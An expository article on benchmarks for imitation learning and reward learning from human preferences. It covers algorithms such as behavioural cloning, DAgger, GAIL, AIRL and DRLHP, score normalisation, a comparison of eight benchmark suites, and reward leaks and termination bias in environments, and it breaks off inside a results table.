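# Benchmarks for imitation learning and for reward learning from preferences

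## What a benchmark for learning from people contains

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. In reward learning, an algorithm uses such recordings, or people's judgments about which of two attempts is better, to infer a reward function (a rule that gives each situation a number for how desirable it is). The system then trains to collect as much of that reward as it can. Researchers use both approaches because, for many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function that captures what people want. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, feedback and scoring rules that researchers use to compare these methods.

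### One small task

The NoisyObs task illustrates the basic vocabulary. It comes from *DERAIL* (2020) by Freire, Gleave and colleagues, a suite of very small test environments. An agent starts in a corner of a five-by-five grid and has 15 steps to reach the centre square and stay there. The environment is the simulated grid with its rules, and its state is the square the agent is on. At each step the agent takes one of five actions (up, down, left, right or stay), and the environment moves to the next state. The agent's observation is its two coordinates followed by 20 random numbers, which it must learn to ignore. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. An episode is one run of 15 steps. The reward is 1 on the centre square and 0 elsewhere, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A perfect agent reaches the centre in four moves, so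 the best possible return is 11 if the reward counts the square the agent is on at the start of each step.

Formally, this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) add the condition that the learner has no access to the reward, which separates imitation from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the grid, the learner would see where it goes but not the rewards of one and zero. Anything it knows about the goal has to come from a person or a substitute for one.

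### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with the expert's observations as inputs and the expert's actions as the right answers. It looks for

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $d_{\pi^*}$ the distribution of states that the expert visits, and $\ell$ a measure of how far $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in state $s$. The trouble lies in $d_{\pi^*}$. After one mistake the learner may stand somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to go by. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound: a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can incur up to $T^2\epsilon$ extra cost over $T$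 steps. Suppose each step off the centre of the grid costs 1. With $T = 15$ and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows 2.25 lost steps.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner runs its current policy $\hat{\pi}_i$, the expert labels every state visited with the action it would have taken there, and the new pairs join the old ones before the next round of training:

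$$\mathcal{D} \leftarrow \mathcal{D} \cup \{(s, \pi^*(s))\}, \qquad \hat{\pi}_{i+1} = \text{the policy that best fits } \mathcal{D}$$

With DAgger, the training data cover the states that the learner itself reaches. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on its own states incurs at most $uT\epsilon$ extra cost, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. In the grid, $u$ is 2 (one step away from the centre and one step back), which lowers the bound from 2.25 to 0.3. DAgger needs an expert who can be consulted during training, so a benchmark that provides only recordings cannot test it.

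The benefit of being able to query the expert is less clear than it used to be. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed BC with a logarithmic loss. It found that, for a deterministic expert whose policy does not change with the time step, the learner's shortfall in total reward grows only linearly with episode length, and that querying the expert cannot improve on this without further assumptions. In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with reward rescaled for episode length, longer episodes did not widen the gap to the expert. The main results assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's, which is easy to arrange when the expert is another neural network but hard to guarantee when it is a person.

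Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward behind the behaviour. In the form that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, it is a maximum likelihood problem over the demonstrated trajectories $\tau$:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau)\right], \qquad p_\theta(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, e^{\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}$$

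The algorithm assumes that the expert takes high-reward paths exponentially more often than low-reward ones, and it adjusts $r_\theta$ until the recorded paths are likely under this assumption. The problem has no unique answer, because adding a term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, does not change the optimal policy. In the grid, adding a bonus for each step towards the centre and a penalty for each step away produces the same best behaviour as the original reward, so demonstrations alone are not enough to distinguish the two rewards.

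Many IRL algorithms also run a full reinforcement learning problem inside every update of the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid this with GAIL, which trains a policy against a classifier $D$ that tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{learner}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{expert}}\left[\log\left(1 - D(x)\right)\right]$$

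Here $x$ is a state-action pair. The algorithm chooses the classifier to maximize $V$ and the policy to minimize $V - \lambda H$, where $H$ measures how random the policy is and $\lambda$ sets the weight on $H$. Training alternates between improving the classifier and using reinforcement learning to make the policy harder to distinguish from the expert. Ho and Ermon show that this moves the learner's distribution of state-action pairs towards the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation among several agents, restates GAIL in the same terms. However, GAIL does not recover a usable reward because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 everywhere once the imitation is perfect.

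AIRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, builds the reward into the classifier:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The policy trains on $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The term $h$ is meant to absorb the ambiguity in $\Phi$ and leave the reward itself in $g$. If the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ takes only the state as input, and the dynamics are deterministic, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. A high $D$ means "learner" in Ho and Ermon's formula but "expert" in AIRL, so the sign is worth checking when reading code for both methods.

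### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (DRLHP), Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour. Their method alternates between fitting a reward function $\hat{r}$ to all the comparisons so far and training the policy on $\hat{r}$ with ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved policy then generates the clips for the next comparisons. When they instead used only comparisons from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies.

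The link between reward and judgment is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. For two behaviour segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$. Fitting $\hat{r}$ means minimising the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the preference labels. A tie counts as half a vote for each side, and Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the rater could not compare.

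If one clip from the grid has three steps on the centre and another has one, their sums under the true reward are 3 and 1, and the formula gives the better clip a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, of being preferred. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so adding a constant to the reward does not change it when the clips are equally long. Doubling the reward raises it to 0.98, so the scale of the learned reward reflects an estimate of how consistent the rater is.

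The formula rests on three rather optimistic assumptions about human judgment. The first is that a person's preference depends on the sum of rewards within each clip, with early and late steps weighted equally. The second is that one reward function fits every rater. The third is that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in total reward between the clips grows. Christiano and colleagues did not accept the third assumption and instead assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes Bradley-Terry as a widely used approximation of human data, which seems accurate.

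### The parts of a benchmark

To test any of these algorithms, a researcher needs an environment, a source of feedback, a limit on the amount of feedback, a ground-truth reward that the learner never sees, a way to score behaviour, and baselines to compare the score with. The original experiments on GAIL and DRLHP had all six.

| Part | Ho and Ermon | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to a running humanoid | Eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games |
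| Source of feedback | Demonstrations by policies trained on the true cost | Mostly contractors with a one- or two-sentence task description; also a simulated teacher |
| Feedback budget | Varying numbers of trajectories, about 50 state-action pairs each | 700 human comparisons per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game |
| Ground-truth reward | The cost function supplied with each task | The task's own reward, with some changes |
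| Scorer | True return, scaled so that random is 0 and expert is 1 | True return |
| Baselines | BC and two earlier apprenticeship learning methods | Reinforcement learning on the true reward |

A single row can't fully describe the budget, because feedback is only one of the resources a learner uses. GAIL did well with few demonstrations, but Ho and Ermon report that it needed about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the experts from the true cost. BC needs no interaction. A comparison that fixes the number of demonstrations but not the number of environment steps can therefore unintentionally favour GAIL. Human raters' time also belongs in the budget. The comparisons of Christiano and colleagues took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time per experiment.

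Few researchers now write their own baselines from scratch. *IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) provides a library of seven algorithms, including BC, DAgger, GAIL, AIRL and DRLHP, with tests and reference results.

### Borrowed tasks with the reward hidden

Almost all the environments in the table are reinforcement learning tasks built for other purposes, most of them from OpenAI's Gym collection. Researchers adapted them by withholding the reward from the learner. This is very convenient because they can use the programmed reward to train an expert that produces as many demonstrations as they want, to answer preference queries in place of a person, and to score the finished policy without a human judge. Fu and colleagues, for example, train an expert on the ground-truth reward, then hide that reward from the IRL algorithm to simulate a case where nobody wants to write one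 by hand.

The simulation is imperfect in several ways. The environment may reveal the goal even with the reward hidden, for instance by ending the episode when the robot falls over. The programmed reward may also depend on things that no rater could see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from Gym's robotics tasks because torques are not visible in a video clip.

Human feedback can also contain information that the programmed reward lacks. On the four-legged Ant task, agents trained on human labels earned a significantly higher true return than agents trained on labels computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot standing upright. A benchmark that used only simulated feedback would not have revealed this cause.

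The largest mismatch is that borrowed tasks already have a programmed reward, while the methods are meant for tasks where nobody can program one. Christiano and colleagues did train a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. But they had no ground-truth reward for a backflip, so the evidence is a video. Good results on borrowed tasks show that an algorithm can recover a known goal from limited feedback. I think that is necessary for tasks without a programmable reward, but still some way from sufficient.

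### The normalised score

Raw returns mean nothing across tasks: 300 is close to the best that a simulated swimmer achieves and a poor result for a simulated runner. The usual remedy is to rescale each return between two reference policies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{learner}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

If a random policy averages a return of 20, the expert 220 and the learner 170, the learner's score is $(170-20)/(220-20) = 0.75$, so its return is three quarters of the way from the random policy's to the expert's. *D4RL* (2020), a widely used collection of recorded data for reinforcement learning, multiplies this score by 100, and *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) still reports imitation results on that scale.

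A policy that does worse than random scores below 0, and one that does better than the expert scores above 1. The expert can be beaten because it is just a policy the benchmark's designers had available, and seldom the best possible. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Gleave and colleagues report mean returns of −272 for the random policy, 3,465 for the expert and 4,172 for DAgger, which gives DAgger a score of 1.19. This is a little surprising because DAgger only copies the expert's choices, but perhaps copying averaged out some of the expert's randomness. It is easier to see how DRLHP could score above 1, because it does not copy an expert. With 1,400 simulated labels, the agents of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained directly on the true reward.

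The choice of expert can change a score more than the choice of algorithm does. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists D4RL's reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280 for a random policy and 12,135 for an expert. The random policy of Gleave and colleagues gets nearly the same return as D4RL's, but their expert, which defines a score of 1 in their results, would score about 0.30 on D4RL's scale. The upper reference also varies between tasks within D4RL. According to *Value Memory Graph* (2022), it is an estimate of the highest possible score for the maze and kitchen tasks, but for the robot-hand tasks it is the score of a policy cloned from human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning. A better policy could therefore score above 1 on the robot-hand tasks, while 1 is close to the maximum in the maze.

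## Choosing a suite for the question at hand

It helps to settle the question before looking at the tasks, because no single suite would catch every kind of failure. A robot arm that copies a person's grasps perfectly may fail when someone moves the cup, and a reward model that is robust to careless labels may still produce behaviour that people dislike. Most users want to know one of five things: whether their code is correct, whether the method matches an expert, whether the behaviour transfers to new situations, whether the method tolerates bad labels, or whether people approve of the result.

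### Which suite answers which question

A low score on a simulated runner is hard to interpret when the code is new, because it could come from a sign error in the classifier, a poor learning rate or a real weakness of the method. Freire and colleagues built small diagnostic tasks for this reason, arguing that realistic benchmarks are slow and unreliable and cannot isolate failures. These tasks are part of seals, a suite that also includes "renovated" versions of popular environments, with the usual clues to the reward removed (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020, *seals User Guide*). The diagnostic tasks are useful for checking code, but passing them is only weak evidence of how a method will perform on harder problems.

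The renovated tasks are adequate for matching an expert if the expert can be a trained policy. If the expert has to be a person, ARISE Initiative's *robomimic* (2021) is the better choice. It provides recorded demonstrations of robot manipulation and algorithms that learn from them. For walking and running, *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) is a newer option. It has nine humanoids, three skeletal models and four quadrupeds, and includes motion-capture data for every humanoid.

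Testing transfer requires a suite whose test tasks differ from the demonstrated ones. MAGICAL (Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms; Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) pairs each demonstrated task with several altered versions for testing. LIBERO instead tests whether a robot arm that has learned some tasks learns later ones more easily. Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for one simulated arm, was built to test learning many tasks at once, but preference-learning researchers now often use its tasks individually.

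The usual choice for testing how bad labels affect a method is *B-Pref* (2021), which replaces the human rater with simulated teachers that err in controlled ways and scores robustness as well as performance. The experimenter knows which labels are wrong and can raise the error rate gradually, which is impossible with real raters. But real raters may err in ways that no simulated teacher does. *Uni-RLHF-Platform* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) provides a labelling interface and crowdsourced labels on about 15 million steps of behaviour. It makes sense to use *B-Pref* to find which kinds of error break a method, and Uni-RLHF to check whether the method still works with labels from real people.

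BASALT tests whether people approve of what a trained agent does. Its Minecraft tasks, such as building a house, have no programmed reward, and human judges compare the agents' attempts. Uni-RLHF also uses human labels, but it scores the policy with a programmed reward, so it doesn't measure approval of the result. BASALT is the most laborious suite to score, because judges must spend time on every new method.

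### Eight suites compared

| Suite | Tasks | Observations | Source of feedback | Scorer | Hardware needed | Current maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seals | Small diagnostic tasks; adapted robot-control tasks and Atari games | Mostly short vectors; images for Atari | Demonstrations or labels that the user supplies | Programmed reward | CPU is enough for the diagnostic tasks | Early beta; last known change September 2023 |
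| MAGICAL | Moving and matching 2D blocks, in demonstration and test variants | Images | Human demonstrations | Programmed score | GPU useful for image policies | Last known change December 2023 |
| *B-Pref* | Simulated locomotion; Meta-World manipulation | State vectors | Six simulated teachers | True return and robustness to label errors | CPU for simulation, GPU useful for training | Undated |
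| Uni-RLHF | Existing datasets, including D4RL, Atari and simulated driving | Vectors and images | Crowdworkers, with five types of feedback | Programmed reward | Web server and database for labelling | Undated; two commits, no releases |
| robomimic | Robot-arm manipulation | State vectors, camera images, depth | Mostly human demonstrations | Task success | Runs with or without a GPU | Active; last known change February 2026 |
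| LIBERO | 130 robot-arm tasks with written instructions | Camera images and robot state | Human demonstrations | Task success | GPU useful for image policies | Unconfirmed |
| Meta-World | 50 robot-arm tasks | State vectors | Programmed reward; scripted experts | Task success or return | CPU for simulation, GPU useful for training | Unconfirmed |
| BASALT | Four open-ended Minecraft tasks | Images | Human demonstrations | Human judges | GPU for image policies, plus judges' time | Unconfirmed |

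The hardware entries are estimates based on the type of simulator and observation, except those for robomimic and Uni-RLHF. Anyone choosing a suite marked "unconfirmed" should check the date of its latest release first.

Robomimic is the best maintained of the five suites with a known maintenance record. ARISE Initiative released version 0.5.0 in June 2025 and was still changing the code in February 2026. For seals, HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* shows a move from OpenAI's Gym to its successor, Gymnasium, followed by one small fix. A third-party index's June 2025 copy of the record for HumanCompatibleAI's *seals* (2020) lists no change after 19 September 2023. The same index's May 2025 copy of the record for MAGICAL dates the last change to December 2023, and the MAGICAL example code by Toyer and colleagues still imports the original Gym. The installation steps for *B-Pref* fetch the latest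 Meta-World code, so a new user's tasks may not match those used for the original results.

A dormant suite can still be useful. A five-by-five grid does not go out of date, and a user who freezes the old software versions can run it for years. Dormancy matters more for suites that depend on a physics simulator or a web platform, because updates to either can break the installation.

### Datasets are not environments

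Many papers name a dataset collection where a reader would expect a suite of environments. An environment responds to any action the agent tries, whereas a dataset only records actions already taken and their results. Recordings of an expert on the NoisyObs grid would show the route from the starting corner to the centre but nothing about the opposite corner. Such a record is enough to train behavioural cloning but not GAIL. Whatever the training method, measuring the finished policy's return normally means running it in the environment.

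D4RL stores observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode markers. Its tasks include mazes, simulated runners, a robot hand and a kitchen. The behaviour varies widely in quality because its sources include random, half-trained and expert policies, as well as people. This range of quality is useful for preference learning, because a rater (or a program standing in for one) needs good and bad behaviour to compare. Minari is a common format and download library for such data. It stores much the same fields for each episode, along with a description of the environment so that users can rebuild it for scoring. It also hosts remade versions of D4RL's data.

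IL-Datasets deals only with imitation. Its datasets, described in *Imitation Learning Datasets* (Gavenski, Luck and Rodrigues, 2024), contain the state, action, reward, accumulated reward and a marker for the start of each episode, with up to 1,000 episodes per environment. The standard loader gives the learner only the current state, the action and the next state, which keeps the reward out of training. A user who asks for 100 training episodes from a set of 1,000 gets the first 100, and the remaining 900 are for evaluation. The expert policies are also public, so anyone can normalise scores against the same expert.

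All three collections store rewards, so the experimenter has to hide the reward column from the learner. The environment version also has to match the data. Gavenski gives this as one reason to prefer his toolkit to D4RL and Minari.

### What papers use

The 2024 survey by Gavenski and colleagues counted 66 environments in the imitation learning literature. Six of them account for more than 80% of all uses: the simulated runners Walker-2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the classic control problems CartPole and MountainCar, and a simulated robot arm. Another 42 appear only once.

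The 80% figure is probably too high. If 42 environments appear once and the 18 others outside the top six appear at least twice, those 60 account for at least 78 uses. For that to be less than a fifth of the total, the top six would need more than 312 uses, or over 52 each, which is a lot given that the survey counts only 119 uses of metrics. It is still plausible that a few environments account for most uses and that many others are rarely used.

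The survey classes all of the top six except the robot arm as "validation" environments, which test whether an agent can learn a task with no added difficulty. The task is the same in training and testing, and every episode starts from nearly the same state. In CartPole, the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed all start between −0.05 and 0.05. An agent can therefore steer into states it has memorized from the demonstrations and copy the actions that follow, without learning anything that would help it elsewhere. The survey cites seven papers that tested only on validation environments.

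This leaves several abilities largely untested. One is coping with obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations, which experimenters can test in the game CoinRun by adding monsters and lava only at test time. Another is handling the consequences of early actions. Researchers often use driving simulators for this, but the survey found each simulator in only one paper. Two papers that use "a maze" may not be comparable either, since one used simple C- and S-shaped corridors and another used grids of up to ten by ten with dead ends. Human judgment is also rare, and only 10 of the 119 uses of metrics were qualitative.

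Work from 2026 suggests that the habit persists, although two papers cannot establish a trend. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) tests on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and InvertedPendulum, all from the same family of simple control tasks. It meets part of the survey's objection by evaluating on 10,000 random starts that do not appear in the training data. But three of the six methods it compares average between 0.99 and 1.02 of the teacher's normalised score, so these tasks hardly separate the leading methods any more.

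Researchers in preference learning favour different benchmarks. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta-World and D4RL's AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, with extra experiments on runners and the kitchen. Its tasks are more varied than the imitation paper's, but its main comparison does not test transfer, and no person judges the final behaviour.

### One GPU and a new preference-learning method

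Suppose a laboratory has one GPU and a new method meant to learn better policies from fewer preference labels. Because the claim is about label efficiency, the main experiment should compare scores at a fixed number of labels. The laboratory should first run the diagnostic tasks in seals, which need almost no compute and can reveal a bug before it wastes a week of GPU time.

If the method can learn from stored behaviour, an offline experiment takes the least compute. The reward model and the policy both train on a fixed dataset, and the simulator runs only to score the result. Yang and colleagues use this set-up, with 10 comparisons per task, segments of 50 steps, five random seeds and the same policy-training algorithm for every method. Using state vectors instead of images keeps the networks small. Gao and Shengjun's *WiseRL* provides tested implementations of several offline preference-learning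 algorithms that can serve as baselines. A method that has to collect new behaviour between rounds of labels would need *B-Pref*'s online set-up, which requires more simulation per run.

The choice of tasks needs some care, because a dataset can give the answer away. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on many offline tasks a trivial reward function already produces a good policy. Such tasks can't show whether a learned reward is any good. Yang and colleagues ran this check on seven Meta-World tasks, and three of the results show how much the tasks differ:

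| Task | Score with the reward set to zero | Score with the OPRIDE method |
|---|---|---|
| push | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| sweep | 29.0 | 78.5 |
| coffee-push | 7.6 | 59.4 |

On push, the new method barely beats a zero reward, and the four competing methods score between 1.8 and 30.7, well below the zero reward. Comparing the new method only with its competitors would therefore exaggerate its success on push. Sweep and coffee-push are better choices, although results on coffee-push varied widely between seeds. The comparison with zero reward also depends on the data. Yang and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over trivial rewards partly to a hard dataset, in which only 5% of the behaviour came from a perturbed scripted policy. The laboratory should therefore repeat the zero-reward run on its own data before choosing tasks.

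A reasonable plan would be to run the new method and two baselines on six tasks from Meta-World and AntMaze, using five seeds and two simulated teachers from *B-Pref*, one that makes no errors and one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. That makes 180 runs, plus 30 with a zero reward. If each run takes two hours and the GPU handles one at a time, the total is 420 hours, or 17.5 days. The laboratory should time a single run first. If the total is too long, it would lose less by dropping a task than by dropping the error-prone teacher or the zero-reward runs.

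If the laboratory has time left over, the best addition is probably a test on Uni-RLHF's existing crowd labels, which requires no new raters. It would need MAGICAL or LIBERO only if it wanted to claim that the behaviour transfers, and BASALT only if it wanted to claim that people approve of the behaviour.

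## Removing clues to the reward from an environment

A benchmark that withholds the programmed reward can still reveal the goal, because its designers also built their idea of the goal into the rules of the simulation. An agent that exploits such a clue, called a reward leak, can score well without learning anything from a person. Leaks can come from episodes that end on success or failure, or from a score displayed on the screen. The opposite fault occurs when the observation omits something the reward depends on, so that no learner could recover the reward, however good the feedback.

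### Endings, scores and missing coordinates

In CartPole the episode ends when the pole falls, and in MountainCar it ends when the car reaches the top of the hill. Such rules speed up ordinary reinforcement learning by cutting out the steps after the outcome is settled. But somebody had to define that outcome by hand, and the definition carries a lot of information about the goal. According to the imitation library's documentation, reward learning in these two tasks reduces to learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. An agent that receives +1 at every step will learn to keep the pole up, and one that receives −1 at every step has a reason to drive up the hill as fast as it can.

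Atari games draw the score on the screen, so a learner that sees the screen could read the reward directly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) therefore describes replacing the score with a constant black background. Other parts of the screen may also indicate progress, such as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

The Hopper task, which simulates a one-legged robot, has the opposite fault. By default, Gymnasium leaves the robot's x-coordinate out of the observation, although the programmed reward depends mostly on how far the robot moves forward in each step. The observation includes velocities, from which a learner can estimate that distance but not calculate it exactly. Gymnasium omits the coordinate to encourage policies that behave the same way everywhere on the track, which makes sense in ordinary reinforcement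 learning, where the simulator calculates the reward. But a learned reward can depend only on what the reward model observes, so a poor result may be due to the environment rather than the algorithm.

### Why adversarial rewards favour long or short episodes

Rewards stop when an episode ends, and reinforcement learning code normally assigns a value of zero to everything after that point. An agent that can end the episode is therefore in effect comparing zero with the rewards it would get by continuing. It should continue if every reward is positive and end the episode if every reward is negative.

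Implementations of GAIL differ in how they turn the classifier's output into a reward. Let $D$ be the probability that a step came from the expert (the convention in AIRL, and the reverse of Ho and Ermon's). Two common choices are

$$r_+ = -\log(1-D) > 0, \qquad r_- = \log D < 0.$$

Both rewards rise with $D$, so both favour steps that resemble the expert's. But because $D$ lies between 0 and 1, $r_+$ is always positive and $r_-$ is always negative. When the classifier cannot distinguish the learner from the expert, $D$ is 0.5, and each step earns 0.69 under $r_+$ and −0.69 under $r_-$. An agent therefore has a reason to prolong the episode under $r_+$ and to end it early under $r_-$, which are both forms of termination bias.

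A well-trained classifier does not necessarily cure this. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and on to the goal. A learner goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The best possible classifier outputs 1/2 for the step from start to middle and 2/3 for the step into the goal. It outputs roughly zero for the step back, which the expert never takes. Under $r_+$ these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner's detour earns

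$$0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44,$$

while the expert's route earns only $0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$. The expert's route would win only if the first step earned less than about 2% of what the last one does.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) reaches a similar result for an idealised classifier that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. Looping forever just short of the goal earns more reward than finishing whenever $\gamma > 1-\gamma^2$, or when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.618. Most experiments use values close to 1.

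On a task that rewards survival, the same bias can make an agent seem to have learned from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with the classifier's output fixed at 0.5 for every state and action. The agent saw no demonstrations and still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It also beat behavioural cloning, but the comparison was uneven because the cloned policy saw only every twentieth step of each demonstration. Kostrikov and colleagues report that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full recordings.

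### EarlyTerm: a test for termination bias

Freire and colleagues turned the three-state example into a pair of diagnostic tasks. From the initial state, every action leads to a second state, where the agent either returns to the first state or moves to a third, which ends the episode. Episodes last at most 10 steps. In EarlyTerm+, every step has a reward of +1, so the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states until the time limit. In EarlyTerm−, every step has a reward of −1, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible, after two steps.

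A random policy has an even chance of leaving each time it reaches the second state. It lasts 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 6 with probability 1/8, and 8 or 10 with probability 1/16 each, for an average of

$$2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + 4\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + 6\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + 8\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} + 10\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} = 3.875.$$

| Policy | Average steps | Score on EarlyTerm+ | Score on EarlyTerm− |
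|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 1 | −3.27 |
| Random | 3.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave at once | 2 | −0.31 | 1 |

For example, always staying in EarlyTerm− scores $(-10+3.875)/(-2+3.875) \approx -3.27$. The wrong bias looks about ten times worse in EarlyTerm− than in EarlyTerm+ because the random policy's return is closer to the expert's there. The size of a negative score therefore means little, and Freire and colleagues cut these scores off at −1 in their results. The important result is whether a method passes one task and fails the other.

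They ran three implementations of GAIL, each with 15 random seeds and 500,000 steps per run. The versions from Stable Baselines and an early release of the imitation library matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version in Justin Fu's inverse reinforcement learning code did the opposite. A new method could therefore appear to beat GAIL on Hopper, or to lose to it, depending on which implementation the experimenter used.

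Preference learning failed in a different way, with DRLHP matching the expert in some runs and doing no better than random in others. The implementation compared segments of equal length, and since every step in EarlyTerm has the same reward, every comparison was a tie. The learned reward stayed at its random starting values, which sometimes happened to favour the right behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to every reward does not change the predicted preferences between equally long segments, so the constant cannot be learned from them. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but if the agent can end the episode, the constant may determine whether the agent does so.

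### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the algorithm of Kostrikov and colleagues, replaces the implicit zero at the end of an episode with a learned value. When an episode ends, the agent moves to an absorbing state, which it never leaves. The observation gets an extra entry that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and all the other entries become 0 there. The classifier trains on this state like any other and so gives it a reward, $r_{\text{abs}}$. If the last real step earns $r_{\text{last}}$, the return from that step onwards becomes

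$$r_{\text{last}} + (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots)\, r_{\text{abs}}.$$

In EarlyTerm−, the expert would spend nearly all its time in the absorbing state. The classifier should then give that state a high $D$, which makes entering it attractive even under $r_+$. In EarlyTerm+, the expert never enters the absorbing state by choice, so $D$ should be low there and the agent should earn more reward by staying out of it.

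Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual reality headset and a hand controller. With $r_+$ and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, whereas DAC learned quickly.

DAC has two weaknesses that matter for a benchmark. It uses the same absorbing state for every kind of ending, so the learned reward can't distinguish success from failure after the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second term of the formula is 99 times the absorbing state's reward, which can easily outweigh any difference in reward between success and failure over the last few steps. DAC also leaves the leak in place. According to the imitation documentation, the correction only lets different algorithms exploit the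 leak equally.

### Neutral reward functions

Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can take either sign:

$$r_0 = \log D - \log(1-D).$$

The reward is zero when $D = 0.5$, positive for steps that look more like the expert's and negative for the rest. With an idealised classifier that gives $+R$ for the expert's action and $-R$ for any other, the agent loses more on each detour than it gains by returning to the expert's path. Neither looping nor ending the episode with a wrong action can then earn more than the expert's route, whatever the discount factor.

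They tested the idea on five small grid tasks. In Empty the agent walks to a goal square, and in DoorKey it must fetch a key and unlock a door first. Only success ends these two tasks early. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors and ends when any of them opens, although only the red one counts. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, even if the agent has not yet opened the red one, and DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives success rates:

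| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
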